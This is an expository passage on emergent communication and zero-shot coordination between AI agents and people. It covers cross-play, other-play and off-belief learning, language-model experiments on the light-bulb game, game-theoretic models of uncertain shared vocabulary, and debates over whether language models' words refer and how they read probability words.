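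Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train each agent to choose messages from which its own observation can be reconstructed. Task reward doesn't affect this part of the training, so a sender can become informative even if nobody is listening and it gains nothing from being understood. The receiver then has a reason to learn what the messages mean. On the paper's tasks, this method beat the standard approach of treating messages as actions to be learned from reward. However, reconstruction works equally well with any labels, so it doesn't settle which message stands for what.

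Language models avoid much of the problem because they start from human words, but they still have to learn to share what they know. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small language model. Each copy received a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeded if any copy submitted all four numbers in order. Teams succeeded 93% of the time when all the copies shared one reward, 35% when they learned by imitating successful teams, and 13% when each copy was rewarded only for its own answers. With individual rewards, sending a number helped only the other copies, so the copies increasingly waited to read their teammates' numbers first, and many never sent their own.

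Early in training with the shared reward, about half the teams had a member that never sent its number. By the end, about 80% of the teams had settled on one broadcast per member. This pattern carried over to teams of eight, which succeeded more than twenty times as often as imitators did, but every method did poorly with teams of sixteen. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once. The agents were also copies that all followed the same policy, so the experiment didn't test communication between strangers.

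### How to tell whether a message matters

Messages can match the state perfectly and still have no effect on what the receiver does. Suppose an AI correctly labels every update "safe" or "unsafe", and the engineer installs every update regardless of its label. Anyone who compared the labels with the logs might think that the two were communicating.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes *positive signalling* from *positive listening*. An agent shows positive signalling when its messages depend statistically on what it sees or does, and positive listening when the messages it receives change what it does.

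Experiments by Lowe and colleagues produced signalling without listening. Two agents played a series of one-round games with random payoffs that both could see, exchanging messages before each chose an action. The researchers measured how much an agent's message revealed about its own next action, with 0 meaning it revealed nothing. With two actions per player, the agents scored 0.20, well above the score for random messages, and one of them seemed to be announcing its plans. The researchers then trained new agents, replacing every message with a random one before delivery. These agents also scored 0.20, although neither ever received the other's messages.

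The correlation was a by-product of the networks' design. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its message and its action. Those layers learned to sort games according to the best action, and the messages reflected the sorting. Agents still scored 0.17 when their message output was untrained, but only 0.03 when they had separate networks for messages and actions.

To test whether receivers were listening, Lowe and colleagues changed only the message and checked whether the receiver's choice changed, a measure they call the *causal influence of communication*. In 89% of test games with two actions per player and 99.9% of those with eight, changing the message made practically no difference. Ignoring the message wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the visible payoffs alone revealed nearly as much about the partner's next move as the payoffs and the message together.

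The same test would work on the engineer. An experimenter could present the same update once labeled "safe" and once labeled "unsafe", and see whether the engineer's decision changed.

Eccles and colleagues ran an intervention like this in Treasure Hunt. In a typical successful run, when one particular symbol was sent, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. When the researchers sent that symbol continuously, the collecting agent reached the tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 normally. The symbol therefore both indicated where the treasure was likely to be and led the collecting agent there.

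Simpler tests can miss real communication or suggest communication where there is none. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always makes the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, so across many random games each announcement precedes each reply about equally often. Counting which replies follow which messages would show no connection, even though the second agent acts on every announcement. Replacing the messages with blanks may produce the opposite error. Neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input, so their score may drop even if the usual messages contained nothing useful.

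Evidence of listening isn't enough either, because a receiver might react to noise. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak requirement and adds a stricter version. Lowe and colleagues recommend using several measures together and always checking whether agents earn more reward with a channel than without one.

### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

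A pair that passes all these tests may still be unintelligible to everyone else. In *self-play*, researchers test agents with the partners they trained with. In *cross-play*, they test them with partners from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two pairs, A and B, by swapping partners both ways:

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A's first agent, B's second agent) + J(B's first agent, A's second agent)]

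Here J is the average total reward. If agents score much better in self-play than in cross-play, they are relying on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with a small game. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. They both gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light bulb or leave it off without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, for 0.5 points.

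| Alice's plan | Bob has the same code | Bob has the opposite code | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with the light | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Remove the barrier | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play. Every pair learned to use the light, because that scores highest with a partner who shares the code. Some pairs used "on" to mean cat and others used it to mean dog. When the researchers mixed the pairs, the agents scored +10 with about half of their new partners and −10 with the rest.

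Removing the barrier is a *grounded* signal, which conveys information without relying on a convention. It reduces the payoff for a correct guess from 10 to 5, but it works with any partner who guesses the animal in plain view. If p is the chance that Alice and Bob share a code, the light has an average payoff of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, so it beats removing the barrier only if p is above 3/4. Similarly, an AI that doubted whether an engineer understood its labels could run the update on a spare machine and let the engineer watch it fail.

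Self-play does not account for this risk because it models the pair as a single decision-maker. Garrido-Merchán explains that this simplification preserves the best payoff the two can achieve but omits which of several equally good plans each will choose.

### Other-play

Hengyuan Hu and three colleagues proposed *other-play* in 2020 to train agents that can play with strangers. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are the relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. Swapping "cat" and "dog" everywhere in the light-bulb game is one such symmetry. During training, other-play applies a randomly chosen symmetry to the partner's strategy, and each agent tries to maximise its average score over all the symmetries.

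In the last column of the table, signalling with the light averages 0, because a partner who has learned "on means cat" behaves half the time as if it had learned "on means dog". Removing the barrier still earns 5, so other-play should choose that and give up the perfect score of 10.

The method needs to be given the symmetries in advance, and it can't prevent arbitrary choices that no symmetry connects. An example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to play cards of each colour in order. A hint names either a colour or a rank. The colours are interchangeable, but the ranks have an order, so no relabelling turns one kind of hint into the other. In Hu and colleagues' tests, agents trained with other-play consistently used rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. They averaged 22.8 out of 25 with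 a partner that did the same, but only 4.1 with one that had learned to use colour hints.

Other-play can also leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two players who must pick the same one of five cards without communicating. Self-play agents settle on an arbitrary card, but other-play agents have no reason to prefer any card, so they match one time in five if both choose at random. The paper proposes that each agent read where the other is directing its attention and use that as a shared cue.

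Wolski and colleagues asked whether other-play would still work if different teams programmed it. Researchers usually test a single program, changing only its random seed. Wolski and colleagues trained 176 agent pairs with 22 versions of the program and kept the 11 versions that played well enough with their own partners. In a cooperative game called Yokai, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions, which shared the same basic learning algorithm. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes cross-play between different algorithms, which is a harder test because the developers need not have agreed on how to train their agents.

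### Off-belief learning

*Off-belief learning* prevents arbitrary codes by changing what agents infer from past actions. An agent learns a policy π₁ while assuming that everyone has followed some fixed policy π₀ up to now and will follow π₁ from now on. After a history h, it values an action a as

Q(a, h) = Σₛ P(s | h, π₀) × V(a, s, π₁),

where s is a possible state of the game and V is the average payoff from taking a in that state and following π₁ afterwards. If π₀ is completely random, earlier actions reveal nothing about what a partner privately knew.

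If Bob sees the light on, he assumes that a random Alice would have turned it on equally often for a cat and for a dog. Guessing would then average 0, so he declines to guess and takes 0.5. If the barrier is gone, he sees the pet and guesses correctly. Alice can therefore work out that using the light would earn 0.5, ending the game would earn 1, and removing the barrier would earn 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the barrier, as all ten independently trained pairs learned to do. By design, off-belief learning leads to babbling on the light, which carries no penalty, and relies instead on removing the barrier, which needs no code.

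The assumption about the future is essential. Under an older method, in which Alice learns the best response to a random partner, she would end the game for a payoff of 1, because a random Bob would probably waste the information even if he saw the pet.

Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has exactly one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed setting for how much randomness the learned policy keeps. Independently trained agents should therefore arrive at the same policy. The agents can also repeat the procedure, using the first solution as the new π₀, to learn a second level at which they do draw conclusions from their partners' actions, all building from the same starting point.

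The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column uses a partner trained to imitate people's games from an online platform.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a partner that prefers colour hints | With an imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (a method called SAD) | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
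| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 21.8 | 16.8 |

The SAD agents used a different network design, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the others, but their drop from 24.0 in self-play to 2.5 with strangers is still very large. At level 1, agents that avoided conventions scored about three points lower in self-play but lost almost nothing more with strangers. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. By level 4, the agents had recovered the three points, but they still did much worse with a partner that preferred rank hints, averaging 14.5.

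Off-belief learning gives a unique result only when players take turns. If two players move at once and only have to match, it is no different from self-play. A designer can impose an order on the moves, but the order may affect the result. In practice, higher levels of the light-bulb game also began to differ between runs, because some situations came up too rarely for the agents to learn them well.

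The method also ignores any convention that partners form during a game, so an off-belief learner cannot reverse the meaning of a token from one round to the next, as the students did.

### Language models and people as partners

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play the light-bulb game from a written description of the rules. They explained cross-play to the models and asked them to aim for a high score with unfamiliar partners. Pairs of different models still averaged well below the 5 points that removing the barrier guarantees.

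In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no real reason to prefer either code, but turned the light on for a cat anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that it was natural for a light to mean a dog. Several other models, playing Alice, turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, which is babbling in the strict sense.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made things worse, even though both would find the same code natural. When told this, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals.

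More capable models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think found the safe strategy, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the barrier more often, but it had the opposite effect on some smaller models. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play the game. Many paired the animals with the light by listing both in order, but the order varied. Some put "on" first and paired it with the cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which paired the cat with "off". Even alphabetical order depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

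A short written rule solved this particular game by telling the models to avoid any signalling convention they could replace with an equivalent one. With the rule in their instructions, models that played directly removed the barrier consistently and earned 5. Across nine games, the rule reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less with models that wrote programs. The developers must agree on the rule and share a language for stating it, but one agreement covers many games, so they don't need a separate code for each.

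The rule also made the models too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option even in games where they could have established a convention during play. Hayler and colleagues prefer this to the false confidence it replaces, and they note that off-belief learning would have the same fault.

There is less direct evidence about human partners. The Hanabi scores for off-belief learning come from games with a program that imitates people, which can't adapt to an unfamiliar partner as a person might. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) sets up a standard Hanabi test of human-AI coordination. The first entries include off-belief learning, methods trained on human games and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1.

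Another approach is to train an agent with many kinds of partner, so that it learns to cope with habits it wouldn't have chosen. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, do this by blocking some states of a game, which creates many variants and exposes the agent to partners that play imperfectly. They report better coordination with unfamiliar partners, including people, on several benchmarks. Such training can prepare an agent for a partner who plays badly, but the difficulty in the light-bulb game is that both codes are perfect and Alice has only one chance to choose between them.

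## When the parties do not know which words they share

Partners from separate training runs may share no code at all, while Farrell's argument assumes that people share a whole language. Many pairs fall between these cases, sharing most of their words but not being sure which ones. Blume and Board give an example from American electricity policy. People arguing over who should pay for new power lines used words such as "benefits" in radically different ways, at worst with opposite meanings.

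Their model treats each party's command of the language as private information. The sender can use only some of the possible messages, and only the sender knows which. One message, which could be silence, is always available. The receiver may be unable to tell certain messages apart, and only the receiver knows which. Both know how common each limitation is and how someone with it would behave.

### A warning the AI may not have

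Blume and Board's simplest example works like the earlier game in which the engineer matches a level of precaution to an update's risk, with all risks from 0 to 100 equally likely and both parties losing the square of the gap. The AI can always stay silent. With probability p it can also send a warning, but the engineer doesn't know whether it can. (Perhaps some versions of its reporting form have no box for warnings.)

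An AI that has the warning uses it when the risk is above some cut-off. The engineer's best precaution is the average risk given what the AI sent. After silence, this means averaging over AIs that chose silence because the risk was low and AIs that had no alternative. At the cut-off, the AI must be indifferent between silence and the warning, so the cut-off lies halfway between the two precautions. As a fraction of the scale, it is

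[4p + √(9 − 8p) − 3] / 4p.

| Chance that the AI has the warning | Cut-off for using it | Precaution after silence | Precaution after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 49 | 83 |
| 50% | 62 | 43 | 81 |
| 90% | 54 | 31 | 77 |
| 100% | 50 | 25 | 75 |

In the 50% row, silence suggests that the risk is fairly low, but it also raises the chance that the AI has no warning available to send from 50% to 62%. The engineer therefore sets the precaution at 43, a compromise between the 31 they would choose if they knew the AI had the warning and the 50 they would choose if they knew it didn't.

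The doubt also changes which risks the warning indicates. If both parties knew that the AI could send the warning, the AI would send it for any risk above 50. With the doubt, an AI that sees a risk of 55 stays silent, because silence already leads to a moderate precaution.

Communication is still useful. If there is a 50% chance that the AI has the warning, communication reduces the average loss by 27% compared with babbling, although the reduction would be 37.5% if the engineer knew whether the AI had it. Even a small chance that the warning is available helps a little, because a missing word only makes reports vaguer. In the File Deletion Game, by contrast, the user had to be more than 13/14 sure that the codes matched, because a reversed word makes reports wrong.

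Blume and Board call this mixing of information about the state with information about the sender's vocabulary *indeterminacy of meaning*, and they show that it can be optimal. When interests coincide and only the sender's vocabulary is in doubt, a sender in the best equilibrium uses every available word, and each word produces a different action. If a sender starts using a word they had left unused, the receiver's response to that word changes slightly. The change barely hurts other senders, because the old response was already the best one for them, and the sender with the unused word gains noticeably more than they lose. If the sender's vocabulary could be any combination of words, some words must be ambiguous.

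### Words the engineer cannot tell apart

The engineer's limitations have a similar effect. Suppose the AI can report "low", "medium" or "high", but half of engineers have a dashboard that shows "medium" and "high" in the same colour. The AI would divide the scale at 33 and 67 if every engineer could tell all three apart, but in the corresponding equilibrium from Blume and Board, it divides it at 44 and 72.

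The AI uses "low" more often because it doesn't know whether the engineer can read "medium". An engineer who can read "medium" takes a precaution of 58, while one who can't takes 72. An AI that sees a risk of 42 therefore reports "low", although it would prefer "medium" if it knew that this engineer could read it.

When the receiver may not understand every word, leaving one unused can be best. One of Blume and Board's examples has four words, and the receiver almost always confuses the fourth with one of the others, each equally often. In the best equilibrium, the sender never uses the fourth word.

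A language barrier can even help when the parties' interests differ, as the unreliable pigeon did. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example with a bias of 0.3, ordinary cheap talk conveys nothing, and the receiver's average loss is 0.083. With the right kind of uncertainty about the sender's vocabulary, there is an equilibrium in which that loss falls to 0.07, as low as a neutral mediator could make it.

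### The customer who wants a saw

The discussion so far has assumed that only one party's limitations are uncertain and that each party knows what the other believes about those limitations. Blume and Board (2013) drop the second assumption in *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*. In their terms, the parties have *first-order* knowledge of the language if both know which messages the sender has, *second-order* knowledge if both know that both have first-order knowledge, and so on.

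In their story, a customer goes to a hardware shop that keeps most of its saws in the back. She wants a bow saw, a hacksaw or general information about saws, each with equal probability. She can always say "a saw", and she may also know the expression "a bow saw". She and the clerk get the same payoffs:

| Customer wants | Clerk shows a large selection | Clerk brings both saws | Clerk brings a hacksaw | Clerk brings a bow saw |
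|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bow saw | 7 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Hacksaw | 7 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Information | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

If both expressions are common knowledge, she should say "a bow saw" only when she wants one. The clerk brings a bow saw if she says this and a hacksaw otherwise, and they average 26/3. Without communication, he shows the selection and they average 7.

Now suppose that 90% of customers know only "a saw". In another 9% of cases, the customer knows "a bow saw" but the clerk isn't aware of it, and each further step of knowledge is a tenth as likely as the one before. (He may remember that she used the expression on an earlier visit, and she may or may not realise that he remembers.) Doubt then spreads as follows:

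1. A clerk who is unsure whether the customer knows "a bow saw" assumes that she probably doesn't. If she asks for a saw, he shows her the selection.
2. A customer who knows the expression thinks that the clerk is probably unaware of this, so she expects the selection if she says "a saw". She does best to say "a bow saw" when she wants either kind, so that he brings both.
3. A clerk who knows that she has the expression thinks that she is probably unaware that he knows. He expects her to use it for both kinds of saw, so he brings both.
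4. A customer who knows that he knows expects him to reason this way, and so she also uses the expression for both.

The same argument applies at every later step. However many orders of knowledge the parties have, they average 25/3 instead of 26/3 and so lose a fifth of the benefit of communicating.

The average across all customers is 7.133, only slightly below the 7.167 it would be if the clerk's and customer's knowledge were always common. Accepting this small loss is better than having customers who know "a bow saw" always reserve it for bow saws. They would then do better at the higher orders of knowledge but worse in the more common case where the clerk is unsure, and the average would fall to 7.107.

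Blume and Board prove more generally that, when interests coincide, the loss from higher-order doubt disappears as the receiver's best guess about the sender's vocabulary becomes almost certain to be right. The sender can use the best code for her actual vocabulary, and the receiver can use the best code for the vocabulary he thinks she has. This works whenever his guess is right, regardless of what each thinks about the other's beliefs. The best equilibrium must do at least as well as these strategies.

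Doubt can also have less effect at higher orders. In a version of the game where risk runs from 0 to 100, the AI's cut-off for sending the warning is 54.9 when it is unsure whether the engineer knows that the AI has the warning. When the AI knows that the engineer knows, the cut-off is 51.0, close to the ideal of 50.

This theorem is reassuring about the long chains of belief that worried Lewis's readers. But like the off-switch theorems, it assumes that the parties have coordinated on the best equilibrium, which here includes a code for each vocabulary.

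### Enough words but no perfect code

In *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games*, Blume (2018) also studies parties with identical preferences who are uncertain about which messages are available. He finds that perfect communication can be impossible in equilibrium even when both know that the sender has enough messages.

A small example adapted from Blume and Board shows how this can happen. An AI has two of the three words A, B and C, and needs only to tell an engineer whether an update is safe. The engineer has ruled out one of the three possible pairs, but the AI doesn't know which. Suppose an AI with A and B uses A for "safe" and B for "unsafe".

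- An engineer who can't tell whether the AI has A and B or B and C needs B to mean "unsafe" in both cases. An AI with B and C must therefore use C for "safe".
- An engineer who can't tell whether it has B and C or C and A needs C to mean "safe" in both cases. An AI with C and A must therefore use A for "unsafe".
- An engineer who can't tell whether it has C and A or A and B now hears A used for "unsafe" by one and "safe" by the other.

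Starting with the opposite code leads to the same contradiction. If all the cases are equally likely, the engineer and the AI can succeed at most 11 times in 12, even though every AI has two words for two states and the engineer knows this.

Adding one word that every AI is certain to have would solve the problem, because the AI could use it for "safe" and any other word for "unsafe". More generally, Blume shows that perfect communication is possible if the sender has many messages relative to the number of things the sender believes the receiver thinks the sender might know. Weaker conditions are enough if the parties care only about their average payoff before they learn anything about the language.

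### When interests are not identical

Higher-order doubt does far more damage when interests differ. In another game from Blume and Board, two partners each decide whether to invest in a project. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and one partner knows which and sends the other a message before they decide. In good conditions, each gets 3 if both invest and 1 if neither does. If only one invests, that partner loses 10 and the other gets 2. In bad conditions, neither should invest, and each gets 1 if both stay out.

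If it is common knowledge that the sender can say "good" or "bad", both partners can invest exactly when conditions are good and average 2 each. Now suppose the sender may have only one of the two words. A receiver who thinks she may have had no choice of words won't invest, and a sender who might be facing such a receiver won't invest either. But in good conditions she would still like him to invest, because she gets 2 if he invests alone and only 1 if neither does. She would say "good" if it might persuade him, so even a receiver who knows she has both words can't trust it.

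The mistrust spreads to every higher order of knowledge, so the partners never invest and earn an average payoff of 1. This happens no matter how small the chance of a missing word, as long as each further step of knowledge is less likely than the one before.

The argument resembles the *electronic mail game* that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989. Two players want to take a risky action together, but only in one of two states, and only one player knows the state. In the right state, her computer automatically emails his, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a small chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Rubinstein proved that if the players act safely when no email goes out, they act safely however many emails get through. A player still waiting for a reply thinks it slightly more likely that their own last email got lost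 than that the reply did. If the other player would act safely without that email, the waiting player therefore acts safely too, and the same reasoning applies to each further email.

Rubinstein's players know the language but are unsure about the state. Their payoffs also differ, because a player who takes the risk alone bears the whole loss. If they shared the loss equally, they could agree to act on the first email and accept a small chance of failure. The best plan would then be an equilibrium, as it always is when payoffs are identical.

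### Fragile meaning

In *Fragile meaning*, Blume, Noussair and Ye (2024) tested in the laboratory what people do when they can't take a shared language for granted. The messages had obvious meanings, but the participants were uncertain which messages were available. The sender and the receiver agreed on the best action in every state. In some equilibria, senders used the messages literally, and these equilibria gave both parties their highest payoffs.

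The participants' behaviour was nevertheless closer to a pooling equilibrium, in which receivers ignore the messages. Blume and colleagues found that this tendency was stronger when the pooling action, which is the receiver's best choice without information, was best for a wider range of beliefs.

A cautious option with a high payoff also discouraged signalling in Brusse and Bruner's simulations. If the right action is worth 10, the wrong one 0 and the cautious one 9, a receiver should choose the cautious action unless it is at least 90% sure of the state. If the cautious action is worth only 6, the threshold falls to 60%.

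The participants' behaviour doesn't contradict the theorem about small losses, because that theorem requires identical payoffs. Two people can agree on the best action and still disagree about which mistake is worse, as in Blume's example, where a one-in-nine risk of misreading stopped communication. But the experiment counts against assuming that people will find a good equilibrium just because it exists and suits everyone. When Lai and Lim's participants knew that both statements were available, they mostly used the same kind of plain statements literally.

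### What repeated dealings can repair

These models include only one message and one decision, but an engineer and an AI may work together for months. In the saw shop, a preliminary exchange would solve the problem. Before saying what she wanted, the customer could say "a bow saw" if she knew the expression and "a saw" if she didn't. Blume and Board note that apparently idle talk like this can help establish a common language.

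They also explain why one such exchange may not be enough. One exchange works in the shop because "a saw" is always available. If the customer might lack either expression, hearing one wouldn't reveal whether they also knew the other. Larger vocabularies take longer to establish, which leaves less time for the matter at hand.

Steiner and Stewart (2008), in *Communication Can Destroy Common Learning*, give an example in which two agents acquire approximate common knowledge of a fact if they don't communicate, but not if they do. Such failures can arise when messages arrive after random delays, because each agent is unsure what the other has already received. Recording when each message was sent makes these failures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

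Precedent can also restore confidence, as Lewis expected, if both parties remember the earlier case and each knows that the other does. The clerk in the saw shop remembers a precedent, but its use is limited because the customer may not know that he does. A log that the engineer and the AI both consult would be better than two separate memories. The log should include outcomes, because a list of warnings alone shows which words the AI has but not whether it used them for the right updates.

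Rare warnings are the hardest to establish through use. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI can send a certain warning, and expects an AI that can send it to do so for one update in twenty. After twenty updates without the warning, the engineer should lower that chance to 26%, even if the AI can send it and stayed silent because all twenty updates were safe. If the AI sent the warning once as a scheduled test, and both parties knew it was a test, the engineer would no longer have to infer from silence whether the warning existed.

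## Whether people and language models mean the same by the same words

An engineer and an AI that communicate in English may not need to work out a shared vocabulary. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they pick up the conventions in that text. People who write about software use "unsafe" for updates that may do damage, and a model that took the word to mean "safe" would predict their sentences badly. So the n! codes of the lantern game, though equally good, are not equally likely. The models in Hayler and colleagues' light-bulb game disagreed about whether "on" meant a cat or a dog, but no English convention settles that question.

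This is a good reason to expect an AI to mean what people mean when it says "safe". But some philosophers deny that a model's words mean anything, and experiments have found that people and models use words such as "likely" differently.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Form is whatever an observer could record, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the *communicative intent* it can evoke, such as getting somebody to open a window. A speaker chooses words whose conventional meaning suits the intent, and the listener infers what the speaker wanted from the words and the situation.

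In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. A then sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied with this reply. But when a bear chases A, who begs for a way to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it can't connect the words to actual sticks or bears. Bender and Koller conclude that its earlier replies made sense only because A gave them meaning.

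They also put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models handle such questions far better. That counts against the prediction that systems like the octopus would fail at this point. It doesn't settle the argument, though, because the argument covers only systems that learn solely from predicting text, and many current models also learn from images, from people's ratings of their answers and from running the programs they write.

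In game-theoretic terms, the octopus's praise is close to babbling, because A would receive it whether the catapult was brilliant or useless. An AI that reads the server logs can instead send messages that depend on whether an update is safe, and the engineer can check whether they do.

### Whether a model can borrow a word's reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that models don't learn from form alone, because the words in their training text have histories. They focus on *reference*, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. Suppose ants happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. Luke has just read it in a very short article, which is all he knows about Peano.

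The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, yet he still refers to Peano when he uses the name, because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. In the same way, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use each word for the right tree.

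Philosophers call this view *externalism*, and it owes most to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. If it is right, a model's words can refer to things the model has never encountered, provided the model belongs to the linguistic community, as Luke does and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models belong to it. They accept that a speaker may need some intention to use words as the community does, but they think an intention as simple as a small child's could be enough.

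Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the words a model produces have no meaning. Like Lewis, they start from the arbitrariness of conventions, and they conclude that a speaker's intention has to settle which convention applies. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she means part of a car if she is speaking British English and footwear if she is speaking Canadian English. They also note that Kripke required people who borrow a name to intend to use it as the lender did, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

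They doubt that models have such intentions because training rewards models only for predicting the next piece of text. They add that a model represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This second point is weaker than it looks because, in the usual design, the vector is the same only when the word enters the model. The model then updates it repeatedly using the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with one vector near "cave" and another near "cricket".

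Other philosophers try to explain meaning without appealing to intentions. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* assumes that models have no mental states like ours. It argues that names and many general terms in their output still refer to what they refer to in human speech, because training passes the reference on. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* calls this strategy needlessly controversial and offers an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin. Koch's *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025) rejects that alternative. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names connect to human chains of communication, but concludes that its sentences can still be true or false. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) takes a similar position. Mandelkern and Linzen describe it as the view that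 models stand outside our linguistic community, but that their words refer because their output depends causally on how intelligible their training text is.

Another reply is that meaning may not need reference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this view to Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who hold that the meaning of a concept such as "justice" or "prime number" lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. The field remains divided. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

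The engineer doesn't have to wait for a verdict. Luke refers to Peano and is still wrong, so an AI's "safe" could refer to safety and still turn up on dangerous updates. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, for their part, accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from outputs they consider meaningless. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that an ability to refer wouldn't imply that a model intends to assert, persuade or deceive. The engineer needs to know the equilibrium meaning of the AI's messages, which depends on three things that experiments can partly measure:

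- whether the model uses and reads words as people do;
- whether people and models respond to those words in the same way;
- whether the model's reports about itself are accurate.

A model can interpret a phrase as people do and still use it inaccurately. For example, it could take "very likely" to mean 85% but attach the phrase to answers that are usually wrong.

### What "likely" means to a model

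Probability words are convenient for comparing people with language models because an experimenter can ask what number each word means. People don't agree closely on the numbers. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces survey results in which the median reading was 70% for "probably" and 20% for "unlikely", with spreads of about 13 and 15 points.

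In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability, from 0 to 100, each of 11 expressions conveys. They asked each model each question ten times and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, and they gave almost the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

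The models gave most of the other words higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. People were split on this word, with some answers near 0 and others near 50. Asking models to explain their answers made each model more consistent with itself but didn't bring the models closer to people.

People's average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, rather than 100%, so people told that failure is unlikely infer a chance of success 15 percentage points higher than people told that success is likely. The language models' readings add up to about 96%, which reduces this gap to about 4 points. An AI may therefore treat the two phrasings as nearly interchangeable when a human reader doesn't.

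These figures measure how models *read* words. To test whether models also *choose* words consistently, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. A model that answered 50 every time would be off by 25 points on average.

| Model | Average round-trip error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
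| GPT-4o | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |

The larger models do well here, but Mistral-7B's numbers were statistically indistinguishable from chance, so an engineer would learn little from its choice of "likely" or "unlikely".

In early trials, some small models got the direction of the scale wrong, so the researchers stated in the question that higher numbers mean more likely. Even then, GPT-5.4-nano once gave "impossible" a 90% chance when it had to explain its answer. Gordon and colleagues' result about ordered messages assumes that both parties know which way the order runs, and that assumption failed in this case.

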